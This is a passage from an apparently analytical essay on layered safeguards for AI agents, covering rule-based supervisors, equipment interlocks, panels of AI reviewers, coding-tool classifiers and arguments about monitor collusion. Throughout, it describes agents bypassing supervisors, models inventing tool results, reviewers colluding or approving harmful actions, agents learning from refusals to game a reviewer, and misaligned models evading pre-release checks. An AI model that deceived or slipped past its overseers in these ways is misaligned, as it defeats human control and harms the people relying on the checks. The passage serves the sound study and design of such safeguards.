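It does depend on several others, and Gu and Zhu give an example of how each can fail:

| What must be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The net starts in the right state | It holds an approval that no human gave |
| It follows each step correctly | The interface mistakes a request to delete the live database for one to delete the test copy |
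| Its list of forbidden states is complete | Nobody listed a leak of credentials, so the supervisor doesn't prevent one |
| Every action passes through it | The agent calls the deployment service directly |
| Every outside event reaches it | An incident freezes releases, but the net never hears of it and admits one |

They consider the interface the part most prone to error. That matters for the claim that no text can persuade the check, because the interface is where the agent's text becomes an action the net can recognise. (Feeding false data to a correct rule is a separate problem.)

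Even with all five conditions in place, the net controls only which actions happen, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu say that it does not check whether an allowed action is malicious. A patch can pass its tests and scan, get its approval and still contain a back door. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to the validator, which they do not analyse, and to the tests and human review within the workflow.

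### Fixed checks on real equipment

Laboratories have begun to give agents control of equipment that a wrong command could break. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe an agent at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It mainly analyses data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam. Before any motor command goes out, the server that sends it runs five checks in code:

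- The target position is within the motor's permitted range.
- The limit switches, which mark the ends of travel, allow the move.
- The move covers no more than half the motor's range.
- The speed is within bounds.
- A continuous "jog" movement does not exceed its time limit.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the right response was to refuse, such as a request to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on each one, first with the safety rules only in a prompt of about 700 tokens and then with the rules in code.

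| Where the rules were | Dangerous commands that got through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 15 of 200 | 92.5% |
| In code on the server | 0 of 200 | 100% |

All four models failed at least once when only the prompt constrained them. Nine of the fifteen failures were single moves that were too large, and four were targets out of range. Only one came from a planted instruction. The models in this test mostly failed by exceeding numerical limits, which is a more ordinary reason to put the limits in code than the threat of an attacker.

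The comparison has weaknesses. The motors' controller was simulated, and the researchers ran the prompt-only version only once, so 7.5% is a rough estimate of its failure rate. They describe the zero failure rate as true "by construction", since the code blocks exactly what they wrote it to block. Every scenario called for a refusal, so the test doesn't measure the false refusal rate, and a rule against all movement would also have scored 100%.

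APEXA applies a second fixed check to the agent's reports. Tripathi and colleagues saw models present tables and file sizes from analyses that had never run. One cause was a network gateway that sometimes silently dropped the model's request to run a tool. APEXA now rejects an answer that contains a tool request if no tool ran. It makes the model try again and, after repeated failures, reports that nothing ran.

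Checking that a tool ran catches invented work but not bad work. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of a program fitting a crystal structure, which can report success while returning roughly its starting value. They write that proof of a tool running does not establish that it "constrained the answer". The company's restore tests have the same weakness.

### The same interlocks as the operator

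Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, gave an agent access to a sputtering machine, which builds up mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick. The agent writes a recipe and submits it to the machine's control software, which enforces the limits in five ways:

1. A licence setting determines whether the agent's server starts at all.
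2. The agent's key carries one of three levels of access: reading the machine's state, running recipes, or controlling devices manually.
3. A ceiling for the whole installation can lower the level of any key.
4. The software checks every command against the level of its key.
5. The machine's interlocks apply to the command just before it reaches the hardware.

The fifth mechanism is on the path that the human operators' control panels also use, so an interlock that stops an operator from doing something also stops the agent. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to maintain a second set of rules for the agent, which could diverge from the first.

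A shared interlock also carries over assumptions about its user. Here, a human operator applies several rules that exist only in writing, including limits on how fast the power may rise and how long a run may last, and a requirement that a person authorise any new pair of materials. An operator who knows the machine may never come near those limits, but an agent has to be told about them, which puts them back in the prompt.

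Penkov and colleagues do not claim that their five mechanisms would withstand a determined attack, because nobody has tried one. They contrast this with an earlier project on a trapped-ion machine, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own safety filter and found that one stage could be evaded. The filter also approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set, which is evidence about false refusals that APEXA lacks.

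The safety layer has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. Using the laboratory's original calibration, the agent produced a mirror whose layer spacing was 20% off target, when the limit for acceptance was 3%. The recipe triggered no interlock because nothing about it endangered the machine. After the agent received measurements of finished mirrors, the error fell to 2.26% and then 0.79%. The agent's account could not alter those measurements, so the agent could improve its score only by making better mirrors.

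### Harm within the rules

Fixed rules are good at catching actions that come in the wrong order, exceed a range or lack permission. The main objection to them is that they miss actions that are allowed but harmful in context. The back door, the crystal fit and the poor mirror are all versions of this objection. Similarly, the gate would allow the deletion of the company's last good backup, because that backup meets both of its conditions.

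A defender of fixed rules would answer that the context should be written into the rule as a condition. If the catalogue notes that a backup predates a fault, the gate can check for that note and block the deletion. This works when somebody has recorded the fault and thought to write the rule. For faults nobody has noticed, it is better to have a rule that preserves recovery options, such as the one requiring the remaining copies to cover every important date, because it protects the backup even when nobody knows why that backup matters.

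Such rules have to be cautious to work, and that caution has drawbacks. The company would pay to store many copies that turn out to be useless. In the LogAct tests described earlier, fixed rules alone stopped almost every attack but also kept the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Some harms also have no obvious condition for a rule to check. If an agent may email customers, a rule can check the recipient and the number of messages, but it will often miss a confidential plan paraphrased in the text.

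### Three layers, at three times

A rule can also miss context that doesn't exist yet when the rule runs. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of enforcement is enough, however well designed, because the facts that determine safety become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if someone needs it, and leave resting residents alone.

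| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan's fit with the request, policy and ethics | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Once sensors report, before movement | Whether conditions are ones the robot is certified for | Blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
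| Functional | Continuously during movement | Speed, force and distance | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes. The operational layer assumes that the plan visits only authorised rooms, and the functional layer assumes that the robot is operating in suitable conditions. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Here the guarantees are probabilistic, so each one holds in a certain share of cases.

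Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers succeed. The robot is safe only if all three do, and in the worst case their failures never overlap, so they add up:

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%. They add up to 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time, no matter how the failures are related.

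An exact figure requires knowing how well each layer does on the cases that earlier layers have passed:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

If the user layer removes plans that would cause trouble later, the second and third factors might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, which would make the result 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%.

In the earlier table on voting, two reviewers who must both approve a request examine the same question, so a harmful request has to get past both. The three layers examine different questions, and a failure in any one can be enough for harm, so a strong layer can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls from 77% to 62%, and improving the other two to 0.99 each raises it only to 73%.

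Nobody can yet properly measure these probabilities for a language-model agent. Each step the agent takes depends on earlier steps, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that samples are independent, and a new version of the model would need new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call the formulas a target for certification, not a method companies could use to certify a product today.

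The claim that exactly three layers are "structurally required" is also weaker than it sounds, because the proof counts a single component that does all the checks at the right times as three layers with hidden boundaries. The argument supports checking at three times, and there is good reason to keep the checks separate so that auditors can examine each one. The third check is there because physical movement has a trajectory to monitor. A single deletion has none, so two checks might be enough, although the watchdog could monitor the rate of a run of forty deletions.

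Fixed rules are most useful in the two later layers, which check sensor readings, speeds and whether a room is open. The user layer has to check whether a plan does what someone meant. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. In the backup example, the company gave that part of the work to its reviewer.

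## The case for AI services that check one another

The company's reviewer has to judge whether deleting a particular backup is what the company meant when it asked for lower storage bills. Supporters of AI reviewers argue that this judgment requires something that can read and weigh the surrounding facts, because an action can be permitted, correctly written and still disastrous. They also argue that several different reviewers can be more trustworthy together than any one of them alone.

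*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example close to the company's. A database agent finds its backup volume 95% full and notices a folder called "active". It takes the name to mean backups still in preparation, but the folder holds the restore points the database depends on. The agent has permission to delete files there and its command matches the approved patterns, so a conventional policy program allows the deletion, which leaves the database with no restore points.

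The recovery rule suggested earlier for the gate would stop this deletion, but not the action in He and Yu's other example, where an agent responds to a connection timeout by opening a database to the whole internet. A reviewer that reads the incident report might notice that the remedy is out of proportion to the fault, even if nobody had written a rule about it.

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* makes the broader case for "AI checks and balances", in which some AI systems criticise and supervise others. Developers can reward one system for giving answers that people rate highly and an auditor for finding convincing evidence that a highly rated answer is misleading, so the auditor might report what the other system hides. According to the essay, this could fail if the systems coordinate against people or if their arguments become too hard for people to judge.

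### Why separate services might not collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task. He argued against the common picture of a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals, and expected the services together to be able to do anything such an agent could.

Drexler saw independent checks as one advantage of using separate AI services. Engineers who build complex systems already analyse a design by several methods, compare rival proposals, send them out for review and have one team attack what another has built. These practices need people who are independent of one another. Drexler argues that separately built AI services could fill the same roles, however capable they become. Several copies of one general agent might not, because sharing knowledge, objectives and a way of making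 decisions could make them effectively one system.

The obvious worry is that the services would collude. Drexler considers question-answering systems far more capable than people, any of which might give deceptive answers for purposes of its own. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that disrupt it, and he argues that ordinary engineering already favours the second set:

| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why builders would choose it anyway |
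|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Several systems proposing alternatives give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Builders want varied critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposing and criticising are already opposed tasks |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | A fixed system applied to many problems keeps no memory of them |
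| Everyone knows that these circumstances hold | Participants lack much of this knowledge | Each system receives only the information its task needs |

The second row matters most for the claim that a trustworthy system can be built from untrustworthy parts. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive plan and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the probability that all ten fail to expose it is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. But more critics also raise more false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 2% of honest plans, at least one of the ten objects to about 18% of them.

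Drexler also answers a harder version of the worry, in which each system is intelligent enough to infer that the others exist and to reason its way into cooperating with them. He replies that such a system would also infer that some of the others are unlike it and have the job of catching deception, so it would recognise collusion as risky or infeasible. The reply depends on the critics really being different. He is less confident about side effects, and says that connected services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour that needs further study. (Other objections to his argument come later.)

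His conditions also concern deliberate deception, but two reviewers that misread the same folder name for the same reason can approve the same bad deletion without colluding.

### How a panel of reviewers approves an action

Semantic Quorum Assurance is a design for AI agents that change cloud systems. It takes shared error seriously and tries to reduce it by choosing reviewers that differ. A request goes through seven steps:

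1. The agent fills in an *execution contract*, a form that names the target, the exact operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. The agent has no open command line.
2. An *evidence chain* accompanies the contract. This is a signed record, to which the agent can only add, of what it observed, which tools it ran and why it wants the change.
3. The system scores how much harm the change could do.
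4. It picks a panel of reviewers to suit that score.
5. Each reviewer examines the contract, the evidence and a read-only copy of the relevant system data. It runs in its own sandbox, with no network connection except a monitored channel to its language model, and the system destroys the sandbox after the vote.
6. The reviewers sign their votes, and the system combines them.
7. The gate verifies the whole package and only then lets the change happen.

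He and Yu's sample contract is a request to remove files more than 30 days old from a folder of historical backups. It requires that the database be online and that at least one backup volume still exist afterwards. The design doesn't rely on such conditions alone, because a volume that an agent has emptied would still satisfy the second one.

The harm score runs from 0 to 1. Its base is the largest of three numbers:

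base = max(*B* × *P*, *γI*, *λD*)

Here *B* is the share of the system affected, *P* is the level of privilege the change needs, *I* is how irreversible it is, and *D* is how sensitive the data are. The company that runs the system sets the scaling factors *γ* and *λ*. A further term raises the score when the evidence is short, old or incomplete, which *U* measures, with its own scaling factor *η*:

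score = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − *ηU*)

Suppose deleting one backup affects a tenth of the store (*B* = 0.1) with moderate privilege (*P* = 0.5), can't be undone (*I* = 1) and touches fairly sensitive data (*D* = 0.6). With *γ* = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.5, the three numbers are 0.05, 0.8 and 0.3. Taking the largest gives a score of 0.8, whereas averaging them would give 0.38 and make the deletion look routine. If *U* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.4, the missing evidence raises the score to 0.84.

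A higher score means that more reviewers are brought in, more support is required from them and less similarity is allowed between them. To form the panel, the system starts with every reviewer that has a valid key and access to the right data. It ranks them by their standing in the relevant field and adds them one at a time, skipping any whose past mistakes overlap too much with those of a reviewer already chosen. It also limits how many can share a model family or a role, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup specialist. Each role has its own instructions. If no combination meets the limits, the system refuses the request or escalates it.

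Each vote counts according to the reviewer's weight *w* and a confidence *c*. The system doesn't take a model's word for its own confidence. It calculates the figure from the reviewer's record and the quality of the evidence. The request passes if the approvals add up to at least a threshold *τ*:

sum of *w* × *c* over the approving reviewers ≥ *τ*

Say four reviewers, each with a weight of 1, vote on deleting a backup, and the threshold for approval is 2.4. Three approve with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, for a total of 2.55, and the backup specialist rejects with confidence 0.9. The total still meets the threshold, because a rejection doesn't subtract from it. But a veto stops the deletion. Some roles can block certain kinds of change alone if their confidence is high enough, and the specialist would presumably have that power here.

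The gate checks the approval itself instead of relying on the service that collected the votes. It repeats the selection to confirm that the right reviewers voted, verifies their signatures, and applies the threshold and vetoes again. Every vote must refer to the same contract, the same evidence and the same version of the system. If the reviewed part of the system has changed since the review, the approval is void.

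The selection of reviewers can be repeated only if the rule for choosing them always gives the same panel for the same request. Such a rule stops a compromised vote collector from substituting friendlier reviewers, but an agent with access to the reviewer list could use it to work out in advance which reviewers it would face.

He and Yu claim that if the gate, its keys and the list of reviewers are sound, no change can happen without a properly approved contract. They treat whether the reviewers were right to approve the contract as a separate, statistical question, and tried to answer it with a test.

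### What the test measured

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios from templates, covering server management, databases and access rights. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the weights and thresholds and the other 400 for testing, running each safe or unsafe test scenario five times.

| Who checked | Unsafe approval rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
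| A fixed policy program | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposer, reviewing its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 unsafe trials. Adding reviewers made no visible difference when they all ran on the same model, since the rates of 21.0% and 18.5% are within each other's margins of error. This is the paper's best evidence for varying the reviewers rather than adding more of them.

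The comparison favors the full system in two ways, though. He and Yu's 18.5% figure for a single reviewer comes from asking the proposer to reflect on its own request. They did not test a setup with one separate reviewer, which is what the backup company has. Every member of the identical panel also used a compact, fast model, while the full system could use two larger models from different providers as well, so some of the improvement may come from using better models rather than different ones.

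He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time, in what they call preliminary tests:

| Version | Unsafe approval rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| All reviewers count as equally reliable | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles in place of specialist ones | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The specialist roles mattered a great deal, so it matters that He and Yu created the whole system as well as the scenarios and the labels. The unsafe scenarios include deleting the only backup, granting unlimited access rights and exposing administrative ports, and the panel includes a backup specialist, an access-rights reviewer and a security auditor. Reviewers told to look for these hazards should do well on a test made up of them. A live system also produces hazards that nobody has written a role for. The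 scenarios used for tuning came from the same templates as those used for testing, so the results are little evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar kinds of change.

The safety figures also leave out the ambiguous scenarios. In one, an agent wants to change a database password, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs that use the password are ready for the change. A careful reviewer should refuse or ask for more information. Requests with missing facts are common in practice, and the 0.3% doesn't show how often the panel would approve them. He and Yu acknowledge that their scenarios are synthetic and may miss rare interactions. When they simulated reviewers whose failures coincide completely, the unsafe approval rate rose to 8.4%.

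The checks were fairly quick. The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk requests, which had two reviewers, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk requests, which had seven. A high-risk check cost about eight cents. He and Yu compare these delays with a median of 12 minutes for a human reviewer, but they assumed that figure for an on-call queue and did not measure any human reviewers. An extra four seconds and eight cents per deletion would hardly matter to the backup company.

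### Four guards with different jobs

Reviewers can also divide the work instead of voting on the same question. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard made of four AI components that monitors a group of agents. The guard checks the agents' messages to one another as well as their actions, so it can block a harmful instruction before the receiving agent acts on it.

Before the system runs, a language model translates the written policy into yes-or-no facts and logical rules. "Do not publish sensitive information", for example, becomes a rule that *sensitive_info* and *publish_content* must not both be true. People can correct the translation before anyone uses it. The four guards then split up each decision:

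- The **state tracker** decides which facts are now true. To save time, it updates only the facts that seem most relevant to the latest message, plus any that the rules for the requested tool depend on.
- The **threat watcher** keeps a risk score for each agent, which rises after suspicious behaviour and fades with time.
- The **policy verifier** works out whether the facts break a rule, and which facts are responsible.
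- The **referee** allows or denies the action and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

The threat score is a running average. If the score is *τ* and the latest event has risk *r*, the new score is *ατ* + (1 − *α*)*r*. With *α* = 0.8, an agent's score rises from 0.1 to 0.28 after one event of maximum risk (*r* = 1), and to 0.42 after a second. At higher scores, the tracker updates more facts and the referee applies stricter thresholds.

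Like fixed rules, this design relies on a final logical test that people can inspect. The models do what a rule can't, such as recognising that a string of characters is a secret key. But the design uses their understanding of context only for harms the policy already mentions. Yang and colleagues say it can't handle attacks outside its registered policies, so it doesn't support the hope that a reviewer will notice a harm nobody foresaw.

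The researchers tested the guard on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its smaller version. The guard blocked 85.2% of the harmful cases, with a false refusal rate of 2.3%. Putting the policies in the agent's prompt instead blocked 82.4%, with a false refusal rate of 5.2%. The guard did better on both measures, but by less than one might expect from a system with four components. On a second benchmark, of office tasks on websites, it had an overall accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 91.1% for an earlier guard called ShieldAgent. Neither benchmark labels individual steps, so the researchers added those labels themselves.

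The most informative result concerns the referee, in which a small model decides first and a larger one reconsiders its denials.

| Version | Unsafe approval rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels of referee | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| One referee only | 0% | 34.1% |
| Both levels, but no threat watcher | 18.2% | 9.1% |

With one referee, the guard stopped every harmful case and a third of the harmless ones. The larger model received mainly the denials, so its main effect was to turn refusals into approvals. This made the guard usable, but the larger model also approved every harmful case that got past the full system. The language-model voter in LogAct similarly overruled refusals by the fixed rules. Whether a second AI service makes a system safer depends on which of the first one's decisions it can change.

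A harmful proposal can also get past all four guards when only one of them fails. If the state tracker fails to recognise a secret key, the verifier reasons correctly from a false premise and finds no violation. If the referee wrongly clears a violation, the action goes ahead. In terms of cut sets, the joint failure of {proposer, state tracker} or {proposer, referee} is enough to let harm through. Yang and colleagues recognise that a clever attacker might manipulate the tracker's reading of an event.

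The guard added 33% to the running time, compared with 62% for ShieldAgent, and nearly doubled the number of tokens, the units of text that language models process. When the tracker updated every fact instead of only the most relevant tenth, the unsafe approval rate stayed the same and false refusals rose to 7.4%.

### Reviewers in everyday use

Even millions of dollars' worth of test scenarios would not show how an AI reviewer behaves in ordinary work, but by 2026 coding tools were using such reviewers every day. The developers' main argument for them was that the human check they replaced had stopped working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asked permission before changing files or running commands, and people who had clicked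 "approve" many times stopped reading what they approved. Some turned the questions off.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode uses another model, a classifier, to review each tool call before it runs. The classifier looks for mass deletion of files, theft of sensitive data and malicious code. Safe calls go ahead, and if a call is blocked, the agent tries another approach. The classifier also reads the conversation and judges whether the action "matches what you asked for", according to the documentation quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Willison notes that when auto mode launched in March 2026, the classifier appeared to be Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is also an Anthropic model.

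A second layer, alongside the review of actions, inspects incoming content such as files and web pages and adds a warning if the text seems to contain planted instructions (InfoQ, 2026). *Claude Code Auto Mode* describes further checks for when the agent starts a helper. The classifier examines the helper's task before the helper starts, each action as it works, and its full history when it finishes. This final check can only warn about what the helper has already done.

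OpenAI gives its reviewer a narrower role. Its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and only requests to cross those limits need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning the feature on leaves the limits unchanged but has a separate reviewer agent answer these requests instead of a person. If the reviewer refuses, OpenAI instructs the main agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask. Vaughan (2026), in *The End of Code Review?*, reports that OpenAI replaced the general model it first used as the reviewer with one specialised for reviewing, and that requests still went to a person by default.

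Both arrangements put the reviewer before the action, so they are interlocks. OpenAI also has a separate reviewer for finished code. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, this reviewer automatically checks every code change the company's engineers propose, and it found more real faults, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole code base and run programs. Such a review is an interlock only if a bad result blocks the change.

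The developers have published some evidence that their reviewers work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans and reported that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests. The tests compare auto mode with how people actually behave, which is the right comparison for a company choosing between the two, but Anthropic was testing its own product.

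Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer's tools team found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. A count of denials can't establish that, because it doesn't separate dangerous blocked actions from harmless ones.

OpenAI's evidence has a similar gap. In another post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals in its internal use. A refusal therefore need not end the task, which was only an assumption in the Petri-net experiment because its agent was scripted. OpenAI measured usability by comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the results partly reflect agreement with people who may have approved requests without reading them. To measure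 safety, it used artificially modified data because dangerous cases are rare in its internal traffic.

### How far these systems meet Drexler's conditions

Drexler thought that builders would create the conditions that disrupt collusion simply by building good systems. Judging by the coding tools, cost and convenience seem to push builders towards a single reviewer from the same developer instead.

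| Condition that disrupts collusion | Semantic Quorum Assurance | Reviewers in coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Two to seven reviewers | Usually one reviewer |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Only where a reviewer has a veto | Yes, but "everyone" is the agent and its reviewer |
| Different histories, opposed objectives | Different model families and roles | Different tasks, often models from one developer |
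| Single, unobserved decisions | Each reviewer starts afresh and works in isolation | The agent learns of each refusal and can try again |
| Participants lack common knowledge | Each sees limited data, but the panel is predictable | Developers publish what the reviewer looks for |

Repeated attempts depart from Drexler's picture. The agent learns something from each refusal about what the reviewer will accept, whether or not it means any harm. OpenAI says it monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. These limits bring the exchange closer to a single decision, but they also interrupt some honest work.

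The third condition is the easiest to overestimate, because services with separate names, accounts and instructions can all run on the same model. OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of the same Codex models that write code. The reviewer has a different task from the writer, which gives it some of the opposition Drexler wanted, but the two share much of their training. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, all four guards ran on Qwen3, and false refusals rose to 15.9%. That version also lacked the second referee, so the shared model may not be the cause.

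If He and Yu's result for identical models holds outside their scenarios, the backup company would gain little from running three copies of its current reviewer. It would do better to add a second reviewer from another developer, tell it to look only for lost recovery options, and give it a veto.

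## The case that added checks protect less than they promise

Sceptics give two reasons to doubt that adding a second reviewer with a veto is a clear gain for the backup company. The new reviewer may approve the same bad deletions as the old one, and adding it changes the rest of the system, sometimes for the worse.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The usual argument for adding checks is defence in depth, using several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the protections failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together a tenth of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

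Dung and Mai then ask which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. An alignment technique is a method of making an AI system behave as people intend, usually through training. They consider seven conditions:

1. Cost: developers won't or can't pay the price of safety, such as lower performance.
2. Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump.
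3. Deception: early in training, models start pretending to share people's goals.
4. Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
5. Narrow training: training a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other areas.
6. Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Generalisation: what a model learned in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

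Their summary table gives these verdicts:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Capability, deception, narrow training, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
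| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, narrow training, judging, generalisation (cost unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost (capability and collusion unclear) |
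| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | Cost, generalisation |

Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by arguing from published research, one technique and one condition at a time. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory. Some verdicts are shaky. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as prone to neither.

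AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have all the same failure conditions. Human feedback shares all of them except collusion, because it involves no second AI. These three techniques are also the easiest to adopt, since they fit the way companies already train models. Debate and representation engineering share only generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Human feedback and Scientist AI have no definite failure condition in common, though capability may threaten both.

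Two techniques that share a failure condition may still fail separately, because Dung and Mai count any condition that creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose a condition holds in 10% of cases, and two techniques each fail independently in half of those cases and never otherwise. Each fails 5% of the time, and both fail together 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were unrelated, but half the 5% expected if they always failed together.

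They assess ways of making models, not services in a deployment. They leave out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. Some of the conditions still apply to an AI reviewer, especially if its developer trained it the same way as the proposer, but the gate has no training that could generalise badly.

The method applies to the backup company better than the verdicts do. The company could list conditions and work out which of its services each would defeat. For example, false entries in the test log would defeat both the gate and the reviewer. A missing note in the catalogue would defeat the reviewer and any second reviewer that read the same catalogue, even a reviewer from another developer.

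### One AI watching another

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth (2022) objects to relying on one AI to oversee another, which he compares to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Researchers can list ways the plan might fail and fix each one, but he thinks this gives them false confidence, because something they didn't list will go wrong. Many plans survive surprises because somebody notices the error and corrects it. But people use an overseeing AI because they can't spot the problem themselves, so when it fails they may have no other way to find out.

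An engineer at a data-storage company replied in the comments that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Disks fail, so storage systems keep extra information to detect and repair errors, and their designers can calculate how often an error will be beyond repair. The engineer would keep adding safeguards to an AI system as long as each was affordable and caught something the others missed. The engineer also suggested limiting the overseer's power. If the overseer can only shut the other AI down, then missing a problem leaves people no worse off than having no overseer.

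This is a good answer for a reviewer that can only refuse, but it doesn't work for one that can overturn another check's refusal, as the language-model voter in LogAct could. It also leaves out the harm of shutting down something people need.

Wentworth answered that storage engineers rely on information theory to prove how many errors a code can catch, and that nobody has a comparable theory for AI. He expects AI monitors to fail together if the system they watch starts to think in a new way. Another commenter in the thread noted that safety engineering relies on failures being random and mostly independent. A capable AI that wanted to get past its monitors would look for a case that all of them miss.

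Wentworth's position is narrower than his analogy suggests. He objects to AI oversight as the main source of safety, but he accepts that people could add it to a plan that had already solved the hard parts by other means. The backup company gets part of its safety from withholding credentials and the gate's fixed conditions, so his objection matters most for the last good copy, which only the reviewer protects.

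### Moving the hard problem

Drexler proposed building advanced AI as many bounded services. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares argues against an imaginary version of Drexler, which he warns may misrepresent the real one. According to Soares, narrow services may lack the general intelligence needed to be useful for the hardest tasks. If they do have it, at least one service has enough to pose the whole alignment problem, so dividing the system has moved the problem into that service without solving it.

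The backup company's arrangement fits this description, since its gate is a short program and nearly all the intelligence is in the agent and the reviewer. Putting them in separate services doesn't make either one's judgment sound, but it does limit what bad judgment can do, because an agent without credentials has to get its request past the gate or find a way around it. Soares's objection is also weaker against Drexler's argument about collusion, which allows each service to be far more capable than people.

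Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes ways to detect whether a highly capable model has come out of training misaligned. Developers would examine the model by about six largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring it after release. If a method gave a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. According to the essay, no single method is reliable enough alone, but a model at about the level of a human expert probably couldn't evade all of them.

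The expectation that the methods are independent is a judgment, and nobody has yet shown how independent they are. Anthropic proposes that researchers who know every bumper, or safety check, try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they succeed, the bumpers need improving, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because the researchers can build only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

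Each round of retraining also gives a misaligned model another chance to get past the bumpers. Suppose a misaligned model has a 2% chance of passing all the tests, and each round produces another misaligned model. After twenty rounds, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The developers would release the model that passed, believing they had fixed the problem. Anthropic thinks a full set of good bumpers might withstand thousands of rounds, but that a handful of rounds could be too many for only two or three bumpers.

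Anthropic also expects the approach to start failing once models reason much better than people, so the approach addresses Soares's objection only for systems near human level.

### When the safeguard causes the accident

In 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the case in discussing Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems will have serious accidents however many safeguards they have.

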